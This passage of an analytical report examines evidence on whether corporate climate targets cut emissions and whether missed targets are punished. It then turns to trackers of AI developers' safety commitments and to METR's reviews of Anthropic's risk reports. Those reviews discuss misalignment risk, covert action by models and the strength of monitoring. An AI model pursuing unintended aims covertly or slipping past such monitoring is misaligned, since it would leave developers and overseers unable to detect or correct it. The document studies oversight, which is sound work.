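The managers who answered know things that no database contains, such as whether a target helped them win an argument about a new boiler. But they can't observe what their company would have done without a target. Suppose cleaner power grids speed up every company's cuts from two points a year to three, with or without a target. A manager who sees cuts speed up after a target is approved may sincerely credit the target.

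The survey also left out the companies most likely to disagree. Companies that lost their commitments without setting a target couldn't take part, and those that had ignored their targets would have little reason to respond. Respondents may also have wanted to justify their own work or please the organisation that approves their targets.

In the survey, 31% of respondents said that the targets had a negative effect on operating costs. This may be more informative than the more flattering answers, because companies have no obvious reason to invent it. It also fits the higher spending that Freiberg and co-authors found, so the targets seem to have cost at least some companies money.

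SBTi also reviewed 22 studies and cites several in which companies with approved targets cut emissions more than others, including the one by Li and colleagues. Its public summary omits the weak results from Sun and colleagues and the vanishing effect in Bolton and Kacperczyk. It does include a 2025 study by Berg and co-authors, in which companies with both an approved target and an outside audit of their emissions data made the largest cuts. Audits may keep companies honest, or serious companies may be more willing to pay for them. Version 2.0 could help separate these explanations, since larger companies will no longer be able to keep their approval without an audit.

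### How much did the targets do?

The expected effect of targets is small compared with the uncertainty, so the weak results don't show that targets fail. Most approved targets for Scopes 1 and 2 require cuts of about 4.2 percentage points a year. If similar companies cut two points a year anyway, then after three years a company exactly on target would emit only about 7% less than they do. Sun and colleagues' range for that year runs from 27% less to 3% more. Their data can't be used to reliably distinguish a group of companies that fully met their targets from a group that did nothing extra.

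The studies make a large and immediate effect unlikely, since it should have shown up by now. They also make it likely that much of the gap between companies with and without targets existed before the targets did. Most plausibly, approved targets led to modest extra cuts in the emissions companies control directly, after several years and mostly at companies that were already willing to act. There is no good evidence of any effect on Scope 3 emissions, which often make up most of a company's total.

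Version 2.0 may allow a better test. Outside high-income countries, a company with a turnover of €451 million must set a Scope 3 target to get SBTi's approval, while one with €449 million and fewer than 1,000 employees doesn't have to. Companies just above and just below the threshold will all have chosen to join, and should otherwise be similar. If those just above it cut their suppliers' emissions faster over the following years, selection would be a poor explanation for the difference. Researchers will need enough companies near the threshold and Scope 3 data accurate enough to detect a difference.

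## Does anyone reward a pledge or punish a broken one?

Rating agencies and the press give companies credit for announcing emissions targets, but very few people react when companies miss them. The best evidence comes from targets that ended in 2020. Since then, some lenders have collected penalties for missed targets. Large customers could put much more pressure on companies than lenders do.

### What happened to the targets for 2020

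*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had reported an emissions target for 2020 to CDP. It included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
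| Met | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

A target "disappeared" if the company kept answering CDP's questionnaire but stopped mentioning the target before reporting a final result. For example, the airline Finnair did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

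Some companies dropped a target because they had replaced it with a more ambitious one. But Jiang and colleagues could check the 2020 emissions of companies whose targets for total emissions had disappeared, and 63% of them would have missed those targets. If the same share applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, another 202 would have failed, bringing the total to 290, or 28% of the sample. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020.

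The 61% success rate also needs some caution because it relies on companies' own reports to CDP. Those reports do carry some information, since companies that reported failure had cut their emissions less than those that reported success. The failure rate alone can be misleading. In the energy industry, only two companies failed, but about 39% had targets that disappeared.

### Who noticed the failures?

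Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed to meet their targets. Only 26 of these reports acknowledged the failure, and 16 did so in plain words such as "missed". In the other ten, readers had to compare the target with the result themselves.

The press covered three of the 88 failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. It covered 48 of the successes and none of the disappearances. All 12 companies that issued a press release about meeting their target got coverage, which suggests that journalists relied heavily on what companies told them. The search used keywords in headlines up to the end of 2021, so it would have missed articles that mentioned a failure only in the body.

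Investors didn't noticeably react either. Jiang and colleagues found no significant response to failure in share prices or trading over three days around the release of CDP's data to investors on 11 October 2021, the publication of companies' own reports, or any news coverage. Companies that failed also didn't get more environmental proposals from shareholders, less favourable media coverage or lower environmental ratings than companies that succeeded, except that the rating agency MSCI gave lower environmental scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

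If unrelated news typically moves a share price by 3% over three days, the average for 88 companies varies by about 0.3 percentage points (3% ÷ √88) by chance, so a real drop of half a percent could easily go undetected. The results make a large punishment by investors unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one.

Kraft Heinz and FedEx may show what happens when people hear that a company missed its target. From one day before to ten days after an article that mentioned the missed target in its headline, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8% and FedEx's fell 4.2%, relative to what market movements would predict. Both companies also received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. But these are only two companies, and plenty of other news could have affected their share prices over those days.

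When companies first announced their 2020 targets, their environmental ratings from both agencies in the study rose significantly, as did a measure of long-term media sentiment. The press covered the announcements of 89 companies but the results of only 51. Share prices didn't move significantly, though that test covered only 90 companies.

### Do shareholders value a promise?

The larger studies of share prices contradict each other. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) covers 2,417 announcements from 2006 to 2023. On average, share prices fell by 0.235% over five days relative to the level expected from overall market movements, or €2.35 million for a company worth €1 billion. They fell more when the target was ambitious, when an outside auditor had checked the company's emissions, or when the company had a long record of disclosure. Companies with larger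 falls later made larger cuts in their emissions per unit of revenue. Investors apparently believed these promises and expected them to be expensive to keep.

*Corporate Green Pledges* (Bauer, Huber and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in the United States. It identified 7,166 pledges by listed companies and estimated that a pledge raised the share price by 0.14–0.34%. The gain came from pledges that were ambitious or described planned investments, while weaker ones had no significant effect. Five years later, companies that had pledged emitted about 14% less than those that hadn't, though the paper doesn't claim that the pledges caused the difference. *The Impact of Voluntary Carbon Goal Announcements on Stock Returns* (Schnabel, Heidari and colleagues) found a larger gain of 0.65% after 188 American announcements.

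The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. Jiang and colleagues looked worldwide for headlines with a future target year. Bauer and colleagues looked for any clear new commitment by an American company to cut its direct emissions, which could include an investment whose headline gave no target year. Shareholders might prefer a funded project to a distant target. But both studies found stronger reactions to more credible pledges, which is hard to explain if investors dismiss all pledges as empty.

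Studies of SBTi are just as divided. *SBTi, Climate Pledges, and Share Prices* (Ko and Prakash, The Regulatory Review) found little evidence that SBTi's approval affected the share prices of large American companies between 2010 and 2023. Research at Copenhagen Business School found a positive reaction to commitments by 1,535 companies, while *Corporate Engagement with the Science Based Targets Initiative* (Pineda Perez, 2025), which studied more than 4,000 companies, found lower returns. Because the results conflict, the true effect is probably small.

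Bendig, Wagner and Lau (2022), in *Does it pay to be science-based green?*, compared 465 companies taking part in SBTi and found that those with better carbon performance also had better financial results. This can't show whether joining improves financial results, because every company in the sample had joined. Good management may also explain both the carbon performance and the financial results.

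There is much less evidence on companies that lose their status. In 2024, Kaspereit reviewed 20 studies of SBTi and found that they focused on why companies commit to and set targets, not on removals. So it isn't clear whether shareholders reacted when SBTi removed 239 net-zero commitments that March.

### Investors who ask questions

Shareholders can also put pressure on a company by talking to its managers. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions, and reputation risk*, tested whether this makes companies' promises more precise. They used a language model to read 14,584 annual reports that 1,543 large companies published over ten years, and sorted the climate commitments into specific and vague ones. Their cheap talk index is a simple ratio:

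cheap talk = vague commitments ÷ all commitments

If Ashby's report contained ten commitments and four had no figures, it would score 0.4. According to Bingler and colleagues' summary of the work, climate commitments increased by nearly 20% between 2010 and 2020, while the ratio of vague to specific commitments rose by almost 80%.

The paper then compares three initiatives. Companies that supported the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, a voluntary reporting framework, became vaguer. Companies selected by Climate Action 100+, a group of investors who press companies directly, became more specific. The result for SBTi was not statistically significant, although companies seemed to improve slightly after a year.

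This makes sense, because a company can endorse a reporting framework without anyone asking it a question, whereas an investor can reply to a vague answer and ask for a number. But the investors didn't choose companies at random, and the ones they chose may also have faced other pressure. The index also measures only wording, so Ashby's promise of a 42% cut would count as specific even if the company never replaced a furnace.

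Even these investors have trouble noticing when a company drops a target. Climate Action 100+'s *What GHG Target Regressions in the U.S. Mean for Investors* reports that a handful of American companies have revised or removed targets, and that companies often leave such targets out of their latest reports without explanation. Some investors now track and respond to these changes, which is more attention than the targets for 2020 that disappeared seem to have received.

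### Lenders reward targets, and a few penalise failure

Banks give companies with targets a modest discount. In *Climate risk, bank lending and monetary policy*, Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues studied loans to listed companies in the euro area between September 2018 and December 2022. After adjusting for default risk and other differences, they found that companies with a target paid about 0.07–0.10 percentage points less in interest. Ashby would therefore save €35,000–50,000 a year on a €50 million loan. A later seminar report by SFL puts the discount found in the same research at 0.16 percentage points.

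The discount was larger at banks that had made their own commitments to SBTi. But Altavilla and colleagues counted any target a borrower had disclosed, so their result doesn't show that banks give an extra discount for SBTi's approval.

The American evidence is similar but less stable. *Carbon Risk in Loan Pricing* (Dong, Hengge and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a target lowered the interest rate by about 19 basis points for borrowers with high emissions relative to revenue. The discount shrank as emissions rose further, whereas in the euro area it was larger for heavy emitters. Lenders had also charged high emitters a little more than other borrowers, but this surcharge disappeared in the 2018–2023 data. *Corporate Net Zero Transition and Financing Cost* (Zhou, Williams and Shrimali, 2026) finds that, among energy companies and utilities, fuller disclosure about net zero reduced borrowing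 costs in Europe but not in North America or emerging markets.

Banks can also lend less to companies with high emissions. Kacperczyk and Peydró studied banks that made commitments to SBTi between 2015 and 2018 in *Carbon emissions and the bank lending channel* (2024). After the commitments, high emitters that had borrowed from these banks received less credit. These companies cut their debt and investment, but according to Dong and colleagues they did not improve their environmental performance. A company that can't borrow may be unable to pay for cleaner equipment.

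None of this punishes a broken promise. Sustainability-linked debt does, because the borrower pays more interest if it misses an agreed target. When the Italian energy company Enel missed its emissions target for 2023, the interest rate on five bonds worth €5.75 billion rose by 25 basis points, or about €14 million a year (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The miss also affected dollar bonds worth $4.75 billion.

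Enel had linked several loans to the same target, including a €13.5 billion credit line. The interest rate on that credit line rose by only five basis points, or €6.75 million a year if Enel borrowed the full amount. It was the first loan of this kind known to face such a penalty, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Another Italian energy company, A2A, later triggered a 25-basis-point increase on a bond, as Net Zero Investor's *A2A misses SLB target, triggers 25bps coupon step-up* reports.

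These penalties are small for companies of this size. Analysts at CreditSights estimated that missing the 2023 target would cost Enel an extra €107 million until the bonds matured, an amount that would "barely move the dial", according to Energy Connects' *Top Issuer in $250 Billion ESG Bond Market Risks Trigger Event*. The penalties also give bondholders less reason to press a company to meet its target, because they earn more if it misses. After Enel confirmed that it had missed its target, the affected bonds outperformed its other bonds by 0.59% on average, IPE reported.

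Still, the contract solves the problem that Jiang and colleagues found, because Enel had to pay whether or not a journalist wrote about the missed target. A larger interest rate increase would be a more serious penalty, but the borrower has to agree to it in advance. A company that doubts it can meet its target will probably ask for an easier one or an ordinary loan.

### Customers have the most leverage

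A large customer can put far more money at stake than a bank can. Suppose Ashby sells €90 million worth of kettles a year, a third of them to one supermarket chain, and makes a 10% profit on each sale. Losing the chain would cost it €3 million a year in profit, at least 60 times as much as the euro-area discount on its loan. If the chain required an SBTi-validated target, Ashby would have a good reason to get one even if its shareholders and the press didn't care.

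Companies say customers notice their climate targets. In SBTi's survey of companies with validated targets, 69% said their target had improved how they were perceived as a supplier and 67% reported better consumer perception and trust in their brand, though a better reputation doesn't necessarily mean more orders.

A supermarket has its own reason to impose the condition, since its suppliers' targets can count towards its Scope 3 target under Version 1. When SBTi validates Ashby's target, both companies have something to report. But the supermarket gets the same credit whether or not Ashby later cuts its emissions, so it has little reason to check Ashby's emissions in 2031. It may also be reluctant to drop a good supplier over a missed target, since it would have to find another company to supply kettles.

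Purchasing therefore works best at getting companies to make pledges. To make them keep those pledges, a buyer would have to tie contracts to results, for example by asking Ashby each year how many furnaces it had replaced and moving some orders to a competitor if it had replaced none. The strength of that threat also depends on the buyer's share of sales. A chain that bought 1% of Ashby's kettles could put only €90,000 of Ashby's profit at risk.

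### The American rule for contractors

The United States government nearly became a buyer of this kind. In November 2022 it proposed a rule that would have required thousands of federal contractors to publish their Scope 1 and 2 emissions. "Major" contractors would also have had to set emissions targets and get them validated, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAR Council Withdraws Proposed Mandatory Climate Disclosures for Federal Contractor Rule* (2025). President Biden said the rule would make the United States the first country to require major contractors to set targets in line with the Paris Agreement.

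The fossil fuel industry and the US Chamber of Commerce lobbied against the proposal, as Sludge's *Biden admin scraps climate disclosure rule for contractors* (2025) describes. The government announced on 10 January 2025, ten days before Biden left office, that it was withdrawing the proposal. In the Federal Register notice (2025), the agencies said they didn't have enough time to finish the rule under his administration, and also cited changing industry practices and regulations.

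The agencies had had more than two years, so they were partly responsible for running out of time. The next administration might have scrapped a finished rule anyway. But the rule would have forced companies to disclose emissions and set targets to keep government work, a much stronger incentive than a better environmental rating. A private buyer can add such a condition to its next contract without a public consultation, but it can't reach thousands of contractors at once.

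### Does failing really cost nothing?

NewClimate Institute's *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* argues that the current system rewards ambition over action. The targets for 2020 support this fairly well as far as ratings and the press are concerned. They also suggest that companies lose more by being honest. All three failures in the news came from the 16 companies that had openly admitted missing their targets, and none came from the other 72. If coverage lowered a company's share price by 5%, roughly the average for Kraft Heinz and FedEx, the expected losses would be:

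open admission: 3/16 × 5% ≈ 0.9% of the company's value

no open admission: 0/72 × 5% = 0

This is a rough calculation from very few cases, and the articles probably didn't cause the whole fall in either company's shares. But even a rough figure is enough for managers to see that saying nothing is safer.

The argument is weaker for shareholders, because announcing a target may lower the share price. Jiang and colleagues found two likely reasons why companies announce targets anyway, one of which is managers' pay. Among companies whose shares fell after an announcement, only those that linked executives' pay to environmental or social goals went on to cut emissions per unit of revenue significantly. An executive whose bonus depends on such goals can therefore lose money by missing a target, even if nobody outside the company notices.

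The other reason is future regulation. When American regulators moved towards mandatory climate disclosure, share prices generally fell, but they fell less for companies that already had targets. A pledge may work partly as insurance against stricter laws. If so, its value depends on whether investors expect those laws. Existing law can also make a pledge expensive, as JBS's greenwashing settlement showed, but the risk is much lower for a company that never advertises its target.

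In the 2020 data, targets disappeared more often in countries that required environmental disclosure. About 35% of companies in the European Union had targets that disappeared, compared with 22% in the United States. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it, or that companies elsewhere may have reported their successes less accurately. A law that requires companies to report emissions but not the final result of each target would still let them drop a target to avoid missing it.

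Most of the companies reported meeting their targets, even though almost nobody would have punished them for failing. Some targets may have been easy, and some companies may have wanted to save energy anyway. The lack of a penalty matters more when a target requires expensive changes, such as new furnaces, because a company saves a lot of money by abandoning the target.

Jiang and colleagues propose that companies announce the results of their targets on fixed dates, as they do with earnings. Investors and journalists who knew which day in 2031 Ashby was due to report on its 42% target would notice if the company published nothing.

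## Who tracks AI developers' safety commitments, and what have they found?

In May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris the following February, and anyone could check afterwards whether they had. A few nonprofits and academics have tracked this promise and others like it. They found that the leading developers can show they did much of what they promised, but many other companies publish too little for outsiders to tell. Four of the largest developers have weakened their promises to stop if their models become too dangerous.

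### What the companies promised

The White House collected the first major set of promises in 2023. Seven companies signed in July, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list eight commitments. Companies promised to:

- attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, known as red-teaming
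- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated images and sound
- publish what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- support work on problems such as cancer and climate change

Some of these commitments, such as paying for reports of flaws, are easy to test. Others are nearly impossible to test. For example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but nobody can say how much power would be enough. The July version also covered only models more powerful than the best ones then available, such as GPT-4, so a company with a weaker model could arguably have signed and complied without doing anything. The White House created no way to monitor the commitments.

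The second set of commitments came from a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text that 16 companies agreed with the British and South Korean governments. More companies signed later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Seoul text gives a tracker more to check than the first set does.

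| What companies promised | How an outsider can test it |
|---|---|
| To publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Look for the document |
| To set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | Read the framework and ask whether anyone could tell that a model had crossed them |
| Not to develop or deploy a model at all if nothing can keep its risks below the thresholds | Usually only with inside information |
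| To explain publicly any change of approach, with reasons | Compare the old and new versions |
| To explain what part outsiders play in judging the risks and the company's adherence | Read the framework |

The promise to halt a model matters most and is the hardest to test. A company that has never halted one may have controlled every risk, or it may have crossed a threshold without telling anyone. Companies are also allowed to withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details if the harm from publishing them would be disproportionate to the benefit.

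The newest promises date from September 2026, when President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

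### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, published its Seoul Commitment Tracker soon after the deadline passed. The group concluded that most signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to keep at least one part of their Seoul commitments (The Midas Project, 2025). The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, also cites the tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

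*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 companies had published frameworks by December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists at least ten of the 16 original signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But in its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute was still urging two other signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), to publish a full framework. The Seoul text contains no penalty for publishing late.

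### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and her colleagues made the most detailed test of the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, they split the commitment on model weights into three questions: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it.

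They then searched for public evidence on each indicator at each of the 16 companies, a total of 480 combinations. They used only material the companies had released by the end of 2024, some of which they found with an AI search tool. Two researchers separately scored each combination 1 or 0. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time, so 76% is not very high. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

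A company's score is its share of the 30 points:

score = indicators met ÷ 30

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53%. A 0 means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the average does not show that companies broke 47% of their promises. A company may have kept a promise without publishing anything about it, and only the commitment on public reporting required publication.

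The problem is clearest for model weights. Eleven companies scored 0% on protecting them, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that can't be right, because the other five companies scored at most 67%, which would make the average about 21% at most.) Companies have good reason not to reveal how they guard their weights, since the details could help thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so companies can disclose something without giving too much away.

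The scoring is generous in other ways. Companies that make no images or audio got all four points for labelling them. If those points were removed from both the score and the total, a text-only company with 11 out of 30 (37%) would have 7 out of 26 (27%). Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

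Every indicator counts equally, so the commitment on public reporting is worth seven points and the one on model weights only three. This favors companies that publish a lot about their products, even though the theft of a powerful model could do far more harm than an incomplete report.

The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, but they would want customers to know about those anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. Studies of climate targets have the same selection problem.

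Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has kept them. They also suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing, listing what it did for each commitment.

### Which trackers are still running?

Two of the main trackers published new results in July 2026. Others have gone quiet.

| Tracker | Run by | What it judges | Most recent results |
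|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Companies' safety practices and policies | July 2026 |
| SaferAI's ratings | SaferAI | The text of safety frameworks | July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Developers' work on catastrophic risks | September 2025 |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | The Midas Project | Whether signatories kept the Seoul promises | February 2025 |

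The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit whose largest donation came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. For the latest edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D–. The other three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed. No company got higher than a D+ for its preparations to keep control of far more capable systems.

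These grades can capture details that a yes-or-no question misses, but they are harder to trace. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only the averages. A reader who thinks Meta deserved a better grade can look up the evidence, but can't find out which expert marked it down or why.

Companies also supply much of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. To fill some of the gaps, it sent all nine companies a questionnaire, and five replied. The institute's grades count whether a company replied and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably disagree with that statement, so its grade partly measures whether it shares a policy position.

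Small grade changes between editions may not reflect changes in a company's safety practices. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but the institute had also added indicators on safety incidents and military use and recruited a new expert.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, examines what the frameworks commit companies to, regardless of what the companies do. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% on SaferAI's scale means that a framework doesn't mention a practice (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

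A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%. Better frameworks are possible because at least one developer has already written down each of these practices, and others could adopt them.

These scores are very different from those of Wang and colleagues, who gave Anthropic 80% and Cohere 43%, but the two studies are compatible because they applied different standards. Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies had kept their fairly undemanding promises to the White House, while Stelling and colleagues assessed whether the companies' frameworks would meet the risk management standards of a nuclear power station.

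The frameworks did worst on the details outsiders would need to check whether companies kept their commitments. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development, so nobody could show that a company had broken its commitment by carrying on.

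The two active trackers are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks, and the underlying evidence, from SaferAI, but its own experts do the grading. When both criticise the same framework, they may be relying on the same reading of it.

### Anthropic changes its promise to pause

In the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed in September 2023 to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind what those models required. Anthropic dropped this unilateral promise in version 3.0, from February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes a delay depend partly on whether Anthropic is ahead of its competitors.

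Anthropic announced the change itself, arguing that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. *TIME* reported that the company had dropped its central safety pledge. The AI Safety Index now recommends that Anthropic reverse what the index calls a "walk-back" and restore the credibility of its commitments.

The argument is serious, since a pause by one company might only send its customers to another. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and the promise was valuable because it didn't depend on them. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed in between, contain no exception for competition in their promise to halt. They do allow companies to change their approach if they explain why in public, which Anthropic did when it weakened the promise to halt in its own policy.

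According to the index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, and some cite their competitors. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had set up a lasting alternative.

Such conditions can also weaken each other. Suppose three developers each promise to be as careful as their least careful competitor. If one drops a safeguard, the other two can drop it without breaking their promises.

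Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. They would slow or pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that neither company has defined what would trigger such a pause or who would decide.

Anthropic's change was easy to spot because the company announced it. Stelling and colleagues found other frameworks whose commitments had weakened without a clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders have trouble telling a sensible revision from a retreat.

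### Reviewers who can see inside

Outsiders can't tell from public documents whether a developer has crossed one of its own thresholds. METR has tried to find out by reviewing material that companies don't publish. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has also reviewed the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

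In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe misalignment it hasn't noticed is very unlikely to run through all of a model's behaviour. It also argues that if a model did try something dangerous, its safeguards would probably limit many kinds of harm.

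METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company had left out of the public version.

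The reason for the low rating matters as much as the rating. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, the same may not be true of the next, more capable model. Good monitoring could keep working for longer.

The reviewers read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, though METR made minor changes after the company commented. The published criticism suggests that Anthropic didn't abuse its veto here, but readers can't know whether it would have allowed a harsher review.

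METR had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how its staff used the model, and its summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

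Since October, Anthropic has given a METR team more access, similar to an employee's, and has agreed that METR will publish its results. The first of these, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 5 November. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The Seoul commitments call for this kind of finding, and no tracker could have made it from public documents.

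Readers can't check much of the evidence, though. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions had affected them. Outsiders now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is independent and competent.

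Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially. METR raises money through donations. Another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, fits these criteria less well. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

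### What three state laws add

California, New York and Illinois have turned parts of these voluntary promises into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the Seoul promise to explain changes is now a legal duty in California. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.

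New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered.

California can also fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to make weaker ones. A developer runs almost no risk of a fine if it writes "we may consider halting" instead of "we will halt training if the model passes this test," which a regulator could enforce.

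As American and European legal deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks or expanded their existing ones, according to the Future of Life Institute. So far, then, the laws don't seem to have made frameworks shorter. Some frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

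The Illinois law, SB 315, goes furthest. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. No other state required this when the governor signed the law in July 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records could establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised and what it did with the results. But if the developer's framework lets executives decide whether to pause, the auditor may have to accept their decision.

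## Which features of climate tracking carry over to AI safety?

Deadlines and public registers would carry over from climate pledges to AI safety fairly easily. But AI has no equivalent of the most useful feature of climate tracking, a single unit for measuring what every company does, and much of the rest of climate tracking depends on that unit.

### Who has compared the two fields

Matus and Veale (2022), in *Certification systems for machine learning*, argued that schemes for certifying AI should build on sustainability labels instead of networking standards. A manufacturer follows a networking standard because its device won't connect otherwise, but an AI developer has no similar incentive to follow a safety standard. Buyers also can't see how a developer collected its training data, just as shoppers can't see the emissions from making a kettle. Witzel and Bhargava (2023), in *AI-Related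 Risk*, argued for overseeing AI through environmental, social and governance reporting.

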